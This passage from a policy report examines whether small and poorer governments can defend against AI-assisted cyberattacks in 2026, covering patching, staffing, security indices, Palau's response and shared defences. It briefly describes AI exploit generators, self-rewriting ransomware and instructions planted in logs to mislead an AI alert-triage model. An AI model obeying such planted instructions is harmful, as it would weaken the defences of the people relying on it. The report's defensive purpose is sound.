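Many offices have no reliable inventory of their systems. When a warning arrives about a flaw in some program, someone has to phone every ministry to find out who runs it, and some of the people who answer won't know. Forgotten servers are also missing from the statistics, so a government can report excellent patching times while its worst systems go uncounted.

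Old systems delay fixes even when everyone knows about them. A customs office might rely on a fifteen-year-old program written for it by a company that no longer exists. The program works only on an old operating system whose maker has stopped issuing patches, so each new flaw in that system stays unpatched indefinitely. The office can restrict access to the machine, but a proper fix means replacing the program, which may cost more than its entire yearly IT budget. Even when a patch exists, a cautious administrator will want to try it on a copy first. An office without a test copy has to choose between risking an outage at the border and leaving the flaw unpatched.

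Public procurement rules can then add long administrative delays to a technical job. Tenders and spending approvals are useful, especially where corruption is a problem, but they suit planned purchases such as buildings better than the urgent replacement of a vulnerable server. Donor grants typically pay for equipment and a few years of support, after which the government has to fund renewals. If it can't, a firewall bought with the grant stays in place but stops receiving updates, and can become a way in for attackers.

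Where a supplier runs the system, the government may not control W at all. In November 2026, attackers stole personal data about residents and staff of 82 Flemish municipalities, with about 1.2 million inhabitants in total, from a single service provider. According to Lahousse's account of an investigation by the security companies Secutec and SOCRadar, the provider had left its administration system open to the internet behind a weak password, had not encrypted the files, and had not separated one municipality's data from another's. The attackers directed an AI agent that ran on DeepSeek.

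The investigators found no sign that the attacker entered the municipalities' own networks. A town could therefore have patched every server on the day the update came out and still lost its residents' identity-card and bank account numbers. Lahousse points out that many of these councils use the same applications, but each largely has to judge for itself whether they are safe. The 82 small IT departments probably either lacked the time to check their shared supplier or each assumed that another had done it.

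A patch couldn't have fixed the hole in this case either, because it was a weak password on an exposed system. Eye Security, a Dutch company that fought off a multi-day ARTEX attack on a client, found that AI agents get around missing or weak defences but don't break those that are properly in place. That is encouraging for well-run organisations, but the rest have to find the money to protect every exposed system, because an agent may try them all.

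All of this work needs skilled people, and governments struggle to keep them. A security analyst may be paid the same as any other government clerk of the same grade, while a local bank or an employer abroad pays several times as much. Training can speed up departures, since a recognised certificate makes it easier to get a job elsewhere. Turnover weakens a team even when every post is filled. If analysts stay for two years on average and need six months to become useful, a quarter of the team is still learning at any time. In a team of six, that leaves four or five people who can work alone, too few to keep one post staffed around the clock. The person who leaves may also have been the only one who knew how an old customs program worked.

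### Measurements from poorer countries

There is the least data on the governments where these problems are worst. Verizon's 43-day median covers many kinds of organisation, and a ministry in a low-income country could easily be much slower. Nobody seems to have measured patching times across such ministries. That would be difficult, because calculating W requires a list of systems and a record of when each was updated, which many of these ministries lack.

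Figures for staff shortages are better, though they come mostly from surveys. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, 49% of public-sector organisations said they lacked the people to meet their cybersecurity goals. Their answers depend on those goals as much as on vacancies. An office that has never considered watching its network at night may report no shortage, while one with a dozen analysts and a plan for twenty reports a serious one. A count of the hours per week that someone watches each government's network would be more useful.

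Cybersecurity budgets are hard to compare because much of the spending is counted in each ministry's general IT costs. A government that reports a small cybersecurity budget may be neglecting the problem, or it may be paying for patches and backups under another heading.

The World Bank's *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (2024) estimates that a developing country could raise its GDP per person by about 1.5% if it went from many major cyber incidents to few. For a country with a one-billion-dollar economy, that would be 15 million dollars a year, far more than the salaries of six analysts.

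This figure may be too high. Countries with fewer major incidents may also have better courts, schools and tax offices, whose effects are hard to separate from those of having fewer incidents. Six analysts would also not take a country from many incidents to few. But even a tenth of the estimated benefit, 1.5 million dollars a year, would probably cover one round-the-clock seat in most poor countries.

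One reason governments don't spend more on cyber defence, despite the good return, is that one ministry pays for it while the benefit is spread across the whole economy. That benefit is also harder for a finance minister to see than a new clinic's, because it consists of attacks that didn't happen. The other reason is that extra money takes time to improve defences. A government that doubled its security budget tomorrow would still need months to run a tender and years to train its analysts, some of whom would leave before the government benefited from their training.

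## Are smaller states falling behind?

Governments with limited budgets start well behind richer ones. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) finds a national CERT in 89% of high-income countries but only 46% of low-income ones. These figures show the gap at one moment, and a poorer state is falling behind richer ones only if the gap is growing. A poor government could also be catching up with rich ones while attackers pull ahead of them all.

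There is fairly good evidence that attackers are gaining on governments, including rich ones. It is plausible that poorer governments are also falling behind richer ones, but the case for this rests mostly on argument because the usual international comparisons don't measure it.

### Three meanings of keeping pace

A government can try to match the attackers' tools, to hold its losses steady as attacks increase, or to restore essential services quickly after an attack succeeds. It may succeed at one and fail at the others.

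Smaller states can get the AI tools that attackers use more easily than they can put them to use. NCSC-NL points out that attackers don't need the most advanced models, and a ministry can download the same open-weight models that criminals use. But an attacker can use a model to attack a thousand servers and ignore every failure, while a ministry needs someone to check whether the flaws a model reports are real and then fix them. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that 54% of surveyed organisations named a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for security.

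Holding losses steady is a tougher standard. A government's expected yearly loss is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the share that succeed and the average damage from each success. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what happens if attempts rise fivefold.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Share that succeed | Average damage | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 1,000 | 2% | €50,000 | €1 million |
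| Five times the attempts, same defences | 5,000 | 2% | €50,000 | €5 million |
| Success rate halved | 5,000 | 1% | €50,000 | €2.5 million |
| Success rate cut by four-fifths | 5,000 | 0.4% | €50,000 | €1 million |

Even if this government halved the attackers' success rate, it would still lose two and a half times as much as before. A government's defences can therefore improve every year while its losses grow.

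Quick recovery may be the most realistic goal for a government with few specialists, because it depends more on preparation than on matching the attackers' AI. If ransomware gets through a pension office's defences the day before payments go out, the office can still pay pensioners on time, provided it has kept last month's payment list where the attackers can't reach it and has practised using it.

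Wealthy governments don't always recover quickly. After the attacks of autumn 2026, Canada restored its export-control system within days, while some European Commission applications stayed offline for weeks. Restoring systems also doesn't undo the theft of data.

### What the international comparisons count

ITU's index covers 194 countries. ITU sends each government a questionnaire, checks the answers against documents, and researches the countries that don't reply. Each measure counts as in place, partly in place or absent. Law, technical measures, organisation, capacity development and cooperation are worth 20 points each, and experts recommend how much weight each question should get within its area.

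ITU finds that the gaps between developed countries and the least developed and small island states persist, even though scores have improved overall. The average score rose to 65.7 out of 100, and 46 countries reached the top tier, which starts at 95. Only 30 would have reached it in the previous edition.

An index capped at 100 is poorly suited to detecting a widening gap, because a country that scores 98 can barely rise however much it improves. If a rich country doubled its night-time security staff while a poor one passed its first data-protection law, the index could show the poor country catching up.

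ITU warns that its index doesn't measure the quality of government action. For example, 132 countries have a national cybersecurity strategy, but only 85 of those strategies cover four recommended basics, including an action plan. A high score in one area can also offset a low score in another. Most countries score highest on legal measures, and the lowest average scores are for technical measures and capacity development. Passing a law is much cheaper than staffing a security operations centre, so a government short of money can raise its score without becoming much harder to attack.

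ITU also cites some direct measurements of networks. In one, about 11% of providers in Europe had adopted DNSSEC, compared with 0.4% in Africa. DNSSEC helps stop attackers from sending people to a fake website when they type in a real address. The difference in adoption is better evidence of a technical gap than a count of laws, but it covers only one protection at one point in time.

The 2024 edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index is still the newest, and it uses data from 2023 and 2024. According to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026), governments are answering the next questionnaire between August and December 2026, and the results should appear in late 2027.

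The National Cyber Security Index is more current. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian non-profit, runs it and updates it whenever it accepts new evidence. The index scores each country on 49 indicators. A country earns two points for a relevant law, two or three for a specialised unit or an official cooperation format, and one to three for an outcome such as an exercise or a technology. A committee that meets twice a year can therefore earn as much as a working security programme. The academy says the index now covers 154 countries. It uses only public evidence, so anyone can check the scores, but a government that does good work and publishes little about it will score badly.

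A change in an index's method can also look like a change in a country's defences. Via Baltica reports that Estonia scored 93.51 points in earlier data and 85.83 in an updated version of the index, which then covered 31 countries. The drop is more likely to reflect a change in the questions than weaker defences.

The index doesn't record damage from cyber incidents, so its scores alone don't support the claim by EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy, that a high score means a low probability of incidents with significant impacts. Establishing that would require comparing countries' scores with the damage they suffered afterwards.

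The e-Governance Academy subtracts a country's level of digital development from its security score. For a government with a limited budget, this difference is more useful than the country's rank in the index. A negative result suggests that the country's digital development has outpaced its security, which the government can address by introducing new services more slowly or securing them better.

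In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 31% of respondents lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyber incident, up from 26% a year earlier. In the Middle East and North Africa, 84% were confident that their country could protect its critical infrastructure, compared with 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Some of that difference may reflect how strong the defences are, but people who have just been through a well-publicised attack are also likely to be less confident than people whose government keeps attacks quiet. The regional figures are little help in assessing small states because they group Barbados with Brazil.

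In a World Economic Forum survey published in January, 65% of organisations in Latin America and the Caribbean and 63% in sub-Saharan Africa said they lacked people or skills they needed to meet their security goals. Across all regions, 23% of public-sector organisations rated their resilience as insufficient, compared with 11% of private ones. These figures are self-assessments, and the survey came out months before ARTEX.

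None of these comparisons measures how many attacks were stopped, which is hard to count because governments with weak monitoring don't see most attacks. It would be easier to record how many hours a year attacks take down essential services in each country. Citizens notice when they can't collect a pension or clear customs, so even a government that can't detect intruders could supply rough figures, although it might sometimes mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. These figures would directly measure the third kind of keeping pace.

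### The case that the gap is widening

There are no good measurements of the gap between smaller and richer states, so the argument that it is widening is based on incentives and costs. Cheap automation makes it worthwhile to attack small targets. Defending a small state is expensive relative to its budget because some costs are the same whatever its size. Rich defenders also tend to get the best AI tools first.

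Language used to give some small states a little extra protection against fraud. A fraudster who wanted to trick a Georgian tax official had to write good Georgian, and few could. The World Economic Forum warns that AI translation now lets criminals target people in regions that were previously less exposed to such scams.

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that there would "almost certainly" be a split between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. British intelligence analysts use "almost certainly" to mean a probability of at least 95%. The agency expected this split because it saw only a "remote chance", at most 5%, of everyone having access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

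The agency's forecast was about systems rather than countries. The same ministry can have a well-kept tax portal on the safer side of the divide and a forgotten file server on the vulnerable side. Governments with limited budgets probably have more systems on the vulnerable side, but the agency didn't compare them with other governments.

By the end of 2026, smaller states appear to be behind in access to AI for cyber defence. The World Economic Forum finds that governments and smaller organisations lag behind large companies in using AI for security. NCTV records that in June the US government briefly barred Anthropic from giving non-American users its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

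The agency also expected AI to increase attacks on known vulnerabilities, but evidence of this came late. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the UK agency reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks.

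No agency has published break-in rates for well-kept and badly kept systems from before and after the rise in attacks. Without that comparison, the rise doesn't prove that the divide has widened. Still, the UK agency found that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, as one would expect if the divide were real.

The forecast was less accurate on automation. The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. This may still be right for the most advanced operations, but ARTEX runs with little help from its operator, and the AI agent at DIVD exploited two zero-days.

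The NCSC has since published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture by the agency's head, reports that the NCSC thinks attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. That would be worst for the governments least able to replace such technology.

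### Does AI favour attack or defence?

If AI helped defenders more than attackers, a government could benefit even if it were slow to adopt new tools. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, a review of research on whether AI favours attack or defence, concludes that attackers have the advantage for now and that defenders can regain part of it if their institutions are ready. The review is a thin basis for a general rule because, although its search produced 236 articles, its synthesis uses only the abstracts of 15, seven on attack and eight on defence. The individual experiments it describes are more useful, because each depends on conditions that a government can check.

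In Auto Exploit, two Israeli researchers, Nahman Khayet and Efi Weiss, built a system that uses patches to develop attacks. It reads the public notice about a vulnerability and compares the software's code before and after the fix to find the flaw. It then builds a vulnerable test program, writes an attack, and tests it on patched and unpatched versions. The system produced working attacks for 14 vulnerabilities, some in under 15 minutes, for about a dollar each.

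These attacks work only against systems that still lack the patch. Khayet and Weiss also used test programs rather than live networks with people defending them. They showed that a published patch can give attackers a cheap way to attack everyone who hasn't installed it.

AI also helps software makers find and fix flaws. Martin reports that Richard Horne of the UK agency said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Offices whose software updates itself benefit from these fixes right away. An office that takes 43 days to fix a critical flaw has more patches waiting to be installed, and attackers can learn from those patches in the meantime, even if most of those flaws are never worth attacking. AI can therefore make governments that patch quickly safer and those that patch slowly less safe, which is probably the best argument that it widens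 the gap between them.

Researchers at New York University built PromptLock, an experimental ransomware program, to show how a language model could write new malicious code each time the program runs. Security teams often share fingerprints of known malicious files so that others can block them, but those fingerprints fail if the files keep changing. This would hurt a small CERT that gets most of its warnings from larger partners more than one that can do its own analysis. Monitoring for suspicious behaviour, such as a program encrypting thousands of files at once, should work better.

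The evidence on the defenders' side is weaker. In DASH, a US Air Force wargame, AI cut a ten-minute analysis to almost nothing, but it was helping commanders choose a battlefield response, not protecting a network. Other studies in the review used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to contain intruders at machine speed. These systems can fail when attackers change tactics, and attackers can sometimes fool them into treating an attack as harmless. The systems also need regular testing by specialists, so governments short of specialists may be the least able to rely on automated defence, even though they need it most.

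### What smaller states have in their favour

Small governments may find it easier to coordinate their defences. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* describes Locked Shields 2019, a two-day exercise in which 24 teams from 30 countries defended simulated national infrastructure. The Swedish team alone used more than 20 chat channels. Participants rated the difficulty at 4.3 out of 5 on average, even though the attackers didn't have today's AI tools.

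In a country of 100,000 people, the head of the CERT may know every ministry's IT manager and need only one phone call to get a minister's permission to disconnect a server. That could save hours during an attack. But the response then depends on a few people, and if one of them is unreachable, there may be nobody else who can make the decision.

Small states also have fewer systems to secure. In the earlier exposure model, reducing the number of exposed systems from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of a compromise from 45% to about 6%. But each system may matter more. A country with only one hospital can't send patients to another when that hospital's computers go down.

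Central digital platforms let a small team protect many services at once. In 2017, researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and the government could offer a fix over the internet instead of replacing every card by hand. But the same flaw had put most of the country's cards at risk at once. A shared platform is therefore worth the risk if the government can fix it quickly, but dangerous if it depends on a supplier who can't.

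Some states also have fewer old systems because they put their services online recently. In the UK, by contrast, "risky legacy" systems made up 28% of the public sector's IT estate in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. High costs, skills gaps and fragmented responsibilities make these systems harder to replace. But newer systems will also become outdated unless someone pays to replace them, and going online late doesn't guarantee good security. ITU finds that many countries are active on cybersecurity despite low digital development, while many others have good connectivity but few security measures.

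Estonia is the usual example of successful small-state defence. It has not had another nationwide disruption like the 2007 DDoS attacks, despite repeated campaigns against it. But Estonia is a wealthy country, so its record is weak evidence that a small budget is enough.

### Rich governments are struggling too

The autumn 2026 attacks in Brussels, London and Ottawa showed that rich governments are vulnerable too. But we can't infer from those cases whether rich governments do better or worse than poor ones, since rich ones have more systems to attack and poor ones probably notice fewer of their breaches.

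The UK's problems predate ARTEX. Jarnecki (2025), commenting on the UK agency's 2025 annual review, noted that "highly significant" incidents had risen by 50% in a year and judged that the threat was growing faster than defences were improving. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a news release from November 2026, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A rich government that underspends on maintenance for years faces some of the same problems as a poor one.

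The Dutch national assessment of November 2026 comes to a similar conclusion. NCTV finds that attackers' capabilities and activity are growing while the resilience of Dutch organisations, including public bodies, isn't keeping up. It considers it inevitable that a cyber incident will disrupt Dutch society. The assessment covers August 2025 to August 2026, so it mostly predates the wave of ARTEX attacks.

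In that period, attackers compromised public bodies including the prison service, the data protection authority and the Council for the Judiciary, where they could see employees' personal data. They also stole almost 552,000 files from the municipality of Epe. NCTV adds that Dutch defenders detect and stop only a limited part of Chinese cyber operations against the Netherlands.

The assessment is an expert judgement about two trends that it doesn't measure on a common scale, but its explanation doesn't depend on secret intelligence. Some organisations still haven't got the basics right after years of warnings, and they patch flaws too late even after the national cyber agency tells them that attackers are exploiting those flaws. NCTV blames a lack of ownership, leadership, money and capacity. Only money and capacity are budget problems, so a government could spend more and still fall behind.

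NCTV also finds that small organisations in the Netherlands lag behind large ones. It concludes that they can't raise their resilience on their own, so suppliers, regulators and other public bodies must share the responsibility. The comparison with small states is imperfect, but they face much the same problem of having too few people and too little money for work that every organisation has to do. A small Dutch town can turn to a national agency, whereas a small state has to get help from other countries, companies or volunteers.

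## What can a small government afford, alone or with others?

A small government can do a lot on its own, because the security measures with the best evidence mostly require staff time. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that compare organisations' security measures with the incidents they suffered. Giving attackers fewer ways in had the strongest link to fewer incidents, followed by fast patching.

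These are mostly correlations, and organisations that patch quickly probably do other things well too. Most of the data describes companies, much of it comes from insurers, and all of it predates ARTEX. Still, the top two measures are routine work rather than products, so commercial bias probably doesn't explain their rank. Their rank also fits what defenders have seen of AI agents, which try every exposed system and get in where a defence is missing.

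### Cheap controls

An AI-assisted attack usually starts with a search for systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Taking a server offline, or making it reachable only from inside the government's network, stops the attack there. The closest evidence of how much this helps comes from the insurance broker Marsh, which asked organisations whether they "harden" their systems, for example by switching off features and connections they don't need. Those that did were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim, a much bigger difference than for any other measure.

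| Measure | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Second login check | 1.44 |

Marsh tested each measure separately, so part of each effect may belong to other measures that the same organisations used.

A government has to find unneeded systems before it can disconnect them. In Palau, each ministry sends a monthly report on its hardware and software, which goes into one central spreadsheet. Jay Anson, the finance ministry's chief information security officer, says in Marianas Business Journal that staff must disconnect old equipment from the internet if they can't patch, update, protect or replace it. This takes almost no money, but it does take staff time and lead to arguments with whoever still uses the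 equipment.

A government can also stop the number of exposed systems from rising again. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes that regulators cap how many internet-facing systems and permanent administrator accounts each important organisation may have, and lower the cap every year. The paper bases its defence doctrine on Estonia's experience. Senior Estonian officials co-wrote it, and Nortal, a company that builds digital systems for governments, published it. It gives no costs or measured results, so it offers ideas but no evidence that they work.

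Fast patching stops the agent's next step, exploiting a known flaw. The insurer Coalition found that customers with one unfixed critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running software that its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times more likely. A small team doesn't have to fix everything at once, because attackers never use about 95% of known vulnerabilities. It can start with exposed systems and with the US government's free list of flaws in active use.

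Automatic updates save the most staff time. AFM's *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions*, guidance from the Dutch financial regulator, recommends automating critical updates where possible and advises against waiting. This suits laptops and browsers, but not an old customs program that an update might break.

A second login check, such as a code from an app or a physical key, stops an attacker who has stolen or guessed a password. It would probably have helped the supplier to the 82 Flemish municipalities, whose administration system had only a weak password. A study of Microsoft accounts found that such checks cut the risk of a takeover by 99%. Google found that checks tied to a person's device prevented 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones.

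Marsh nevertheless ranked second login checks last of the eleven measures it tested. One likely reason is that an organisation can protect 990 of its 1,000 accounts and still lose its network through one of the other ten. A government should therefore start with administrators, remote access and suppliers, and allow no exceptions among them. Even then, the check does not stop an attacker who gets in through a software flaw, as happened at DIVD.

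Separating networks limits what an intruder can reach after getting in. If the tourism office's server can't connect to the population register, an AI agent that takes over the server has to find another way into the register. The review has no direct measurement of this effect. The closest evidence is Marsh's result for administrators' accounts, which intruders usually use to cross from one part of a network to another. Basic separation can be cheap where the existing equipment supports it, but somebody has to work out which connections each office needs.

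Offline backups matter in the last step of an attack, when the attacker encrypts or deletes data. A study by the incident-response company Arete and the research firm Cyentia found that organisations with backups were about as likely to pay a ransom as those without. But victims who could restore their systems paid less often, in 65% of cases compared with 84% for the rest, and they paid a smaller share of the original demand. Although this comparison is a little circular, it suggests that a government should spend part of its backup budget on practising how to restore its systems.

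A rehearsed recovery can still be slow. Nevada had written plans and supplier agreements when ransomware hit the state government in August 2025. Meny (2025), in *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, reports that the state took four weeks to restore its services and did not pay the ransom.

Some evidence suggests that combining cheap controls helps. In a survey of Israeli firms, 80% of those without a set of six easy measures had suffered an attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those with all six. The set included second login checks, up-to-date software and a strong password policy. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that in the bank ABN Amro's annual survey of Dutch businesses, the share suffering financial or operational damage fell from 20% to 15%, even though attacks hadn't become rarer. The bank's analyst credited better basic defences.

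Both surveys rely on what firms say about themselves and predate the autumn's wave of attacks. Halving the attackers' success rate would not offset a fivefold rise in attempts.

### Palau's experience

Palau, a Pacific country of nearly 20,000 people, has tried most of these measures. Between 2022 and 2025, ransomware hit its finance ministry, immigration system, national bank and only hospital, according to Island Times' *Palau bolsters cyber defenses following wave of attacks*. Nobody has publicly linked these attacks to AI, but Palau's response shows how a very small state copes with repeated intrusions.

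The government responded by separating its ministries' networks, upgrading firewalls, requiring a second login check and automatically blocking more than 30,000 risky internet addresses. Australia and the US helped. Palau's own staff wrote and rehearsed a response plan, trained colleagues to spot phishing in ordinary staff meetings, and began adding security duties to suppliers' contracts. Anson writes that more employees now report phishing emails, though he gives no figures.

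The hospital attack in February 2025 tested the plan. The Record's *Palau health ministry on the mend after Qilin ransomware attack* reports that the 80-bed hospital was back to normal within 48 hours, while Island Times says it took three days. Both are much faster than Nevada's 28 days, though one small hospital is much easier to restore than a state government.

Palau recovered that quickly partly because Australian specialists helped. Island Times adds that Palau still did many things by hand, which limited how far ransomware could spread. That protection will fade as more services go online, so the government will need to deliberately keep its paper procedures.

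Quick recovery also did not help the patients whose data the attackers had already copied. They published some of it, probably including names, addresses and diagnoses. Stolen files can cause trouble for a long time. Attackers took about 25,000 government files in March 2024, and a year and a half later people claiming links to a hacking group made contact again, according to Isla Public Media's *Palau warns of 'renewed cyber-criminal activity' linked to 2024 ransomware attack* (2025). A small government could reduce this risk for free by deleting records it no longer needs. The hospital data included billing summaries going back to 2018.

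Palau still depends heavily on others. Island Times reports that the country has no dedicated full-time cyber professionals, even though the finance ministry has a chief information security officer. In October 2025 the Senate passed Palau's first comprehensive cybersecurity bill (PINA, *Palau Senate passes nation’s first comprehensive cybersecurity bill*, 2025). A law can require ministries to report incidents, but Palau would still need people to handle them.

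### Services to build once for everyone

Some defences cost little more for twenty ministries than for one, so a government should buy or build them centrally.

The simplest defence is a filter that stops government computers from connecting to known malicious addresses. It can block a phishing page after an employee clicks the link, or cut off malicious software from the people controlling it. Quad9, a Swiss non-profit, offers a basic version for free, so the main task is changing the settings on each network. The filter only works once somebody has identified an address as malicious, and attackers can switch to new addresses, which AI makes easier to automate. Palau's count of 30,000 blocked addresses therefore doesn't show how many attacks the filter stopped, and nobody has published that figure.

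Central scanning has better evidence. A British government service continuously checks 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of vulnerability, tells the owner how to fix each one, and keeps checking until the owner has done so. UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, from February 2026, gives these results:

| Type of vulnerability | Median time to fix before | Median time to fix after |
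|---|---|---|
| Flaws in website address records | 50 days | 8 days |
| Other vulnerabilities | 53 days | 32 days |

The 84% in the headline applies only to address records, which are often quick to correct once someone knows about the problem. The drop from 53 days to 32 better shows how much scanning helps with ordinary software. In the earlier exposure model, with 200 vulnerable systems and the original attack rate, that drop would lower the chance of a break-in from 65% to 47%. At five times the attack rate, the chance would be 96% even with the shorter time.

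These are the government's own before-and-after figures, and other changes may have contributed to the improvement. They also count only from when the service alerts the owner, so they leave out any time before the scanner finds the flaw. But the mechanism is simple, and it addresses the common problem of flaws going unfixed because nobody told the right person.

The £210 million in the announcement is for a much broader plan, so it is a poor guide to what scanning costs. A poor country can start with Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the whole internet and sends national CERTs free daily reports on exposed systems in their countries. Someone at the CERT then has to read the reports and phone the systems' owners, which one person could do for a small state.

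A shared security operations centre saves more money but is harder to run well. Ten ministries would need about 56 analysts to each keep one seat filled around the clock, while a shared centre could monitor all ten with six. Those six would still need useful logs from every ministry and the authority to act on what they saw. Raieste and colleagues recommend giving defenders legal power in advance to isolate systems, with courts reviewing the decisions afterwards. In a small state, this could be a one-page list of who may disconnect which systems at night.

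Australia's experience is a warning against building large shared centres too quickly. Its government spent A$80 million on a pilot in which a few agencies would provide security services to the rest. Establishing the scheme properly would have cost at least A$500 million over two years. The government scrapped it after an independent evaluation found that it wouldn't have significantly improved security, as Brandon How reports in *Cyber hubs program lacked significant value*. It chose a cheaper programme of specific improvements instead, including hardening. A small state would spend far less on a security operations centre, but it could make the same mistake by opening one before its ministries have separated their networks or turned on their logs.

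Moving systems to a large cloud provider shifts much of the patching to a company with many specialists. The evidence is best for email. The insurer At-Bay recorded claims from 0.19% of customers running Microsoft's email software on their own servers, 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud service and 0.07% of those using Google's. The three groups of customers may differ in other ways, but an office with two IT staff probably can't secure an email server as well as Microsoft or Google can.

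Email accounts can cost several dollars a month each. At six dollars a month, a government with 1,000 accounts would pay $72,000 a year, minus whatever it saves on its own servers. Moving old custom-built programs is harder and can cost much more, because someone may have to rewrite them. Poorly configured cloud storage can expose data, so the government still has to control who has access.

The larger risk is dependence on one supplier. A supplier can raise its prices, withdraw a service or have an outage that stops work in every ministry at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A foreign government can also restrict whom a supplier serves, as the US did when it briefly barred Anthropic from offering its newest models to non-Americans.

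Using several suppliers for everything would be too expensive for a small state and would give its few specialists more systems to learn. To decide where a second option is worth paying for, Raieste and colleagues ask governments to identify a "minimum viable state", the functions whose loss would threaten lives, public order, payments or the state itself within minutes or hours. For each function, the government records who supplies it, what it depends on and what staff will use if it fails.

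The list has to be short to be useful. A small island might include only its hospital, emergency line, population register and payment system. According to the paper, governments must also practise using their fallbacks, since an untested one may not work. For a register in the cloud, that could mean downloading a copy every night, storing it with another provider or a friendly country, and checking twice a year that staff can open and use it.

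### AI tools that need no special permission

Governments can use public or open-weight AI models for defence without access to restricted frontier models. According to Digital Watch, the lawyer Philipp Grabensee argued at the 2025 panel in Oslo that developing countries had to strike deals with the US or China to get access to language models. That may be true of the most capable models, but public and open-weight ones don't require such deals.

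DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated code repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average. The teams released their systems for others to use.

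That price covers running the systems, but not the years spent building them or the time of the people who maintain the software. Publicly available models have improved a lot since then. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as highly severe.

A small government benefits from this work mainly by installing the updates. It can't easily review commercial products, because it usually doesn't have their code, and large open-source projects have better-qualified people to review theirs. AI review is more useful for the government's own custom software, because nobody else is likely to look for flaws in a program that only one country uses, such as its customs system.

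Staff time can cost far more than the model. Suppose an AI tool reports 100 possible flaws in that customs program, 20 of them are real, and checking each report takes two hours. That comes to 200 hours, or almost seven weeks for one analyst with 30 useful hours a week. The analyst then has to fix the 20 real flaws and test that customs officers can still clear goods. AI can write the patches too, but a patch that fixes a security flaw isn't worth having if it makes the program miscalculate import duty.

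False reports can overwhelm experienced developers too. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after receiving many worthless ones written with AI. A government that reviews its own code can filter reports more easily, because it can require the tool to produce a working demonstration of each flaw and ignore reports without one. It will miss some real flaws this way, but a team of four can't investigate every report.

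Letting an AI agent attack the government's own systems avoids part of this problem, because a successful break-in is hard to dismiss as a false alarm. In the Dutch test, ARTEX took over an outdated GitLab server for about €2 in AI processing. At that price, one attempt on each of 200 exposed systems would cost €400. The government would need to use a tool it trusts, work on copies of fragile systems and forbid destructive actions. Each successful break-in would show the team what to fix first, though a failed attempt wouldn't prove that a system was safe.

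AI could also help with the alerts that small teams don't have time to read. In a made-up example, a government's systems produce 1,000 alerts a day, almost all of them harmless, and an analyst needs five minutes for each. Reading them all would take 83 hours a day. An AI model that dismisses 95% of the harmless alerts would leave about 50, which one analyst could read in just over four hours.

This helps less at night. About 33 of those 50 alerts would come outside an eight-hour working day, and nobody will stay on call for long if the phone rings 33 times a night. The team would have to set a stricter threshold for waking someone, which means missing more real attacks. It should also check a sample of the dismissed alerts every week to find out what the model is missing.

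Attackers can also mislead the model by planting instructions in the logs it reads, because logs contain text that outsiders control, such as file names and the addresses they request. If the attack works, a model that can only sort alerts will do less damage than one that can also change the network.

Raieste and colleagues propose that AI should contain minor incidents by itself, within rules set beforehand, but they point out that a false alarm could cut off a hospital or freeze payments. A small government could let software disconnect a single office laptop at night but require a person's approval before disconnecting any system that runs an essential service on its list.

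The choice between a public AI service and an open-weight model depends partly on the data. A public service is easier to set up, but logs and code may contain secrets that a government doesn't want to send abroad. An open-weight model run locally keeps that data in-house, but the largest ones need expensive hardware and someone to maintain it. A small team might therefore use a public service for harmless code and a smaller local model for sensitive logs.

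### Who will come when you call?

A government can also borrow specialists from abroad, but the right to ask for help depends heavily on geography and alliances.

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve pays private companies to be ready to help with major incidents. Member states and EU institutions can call on it, as can countries associated with the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, if their agreements allow it. Moldova was the first non-EU country to qualify and received help in September 2025, according to ENISA's *Is any non-EU country eligible to receive support*. Ukraine joined in June 2026, as the European Commission announced in *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026).

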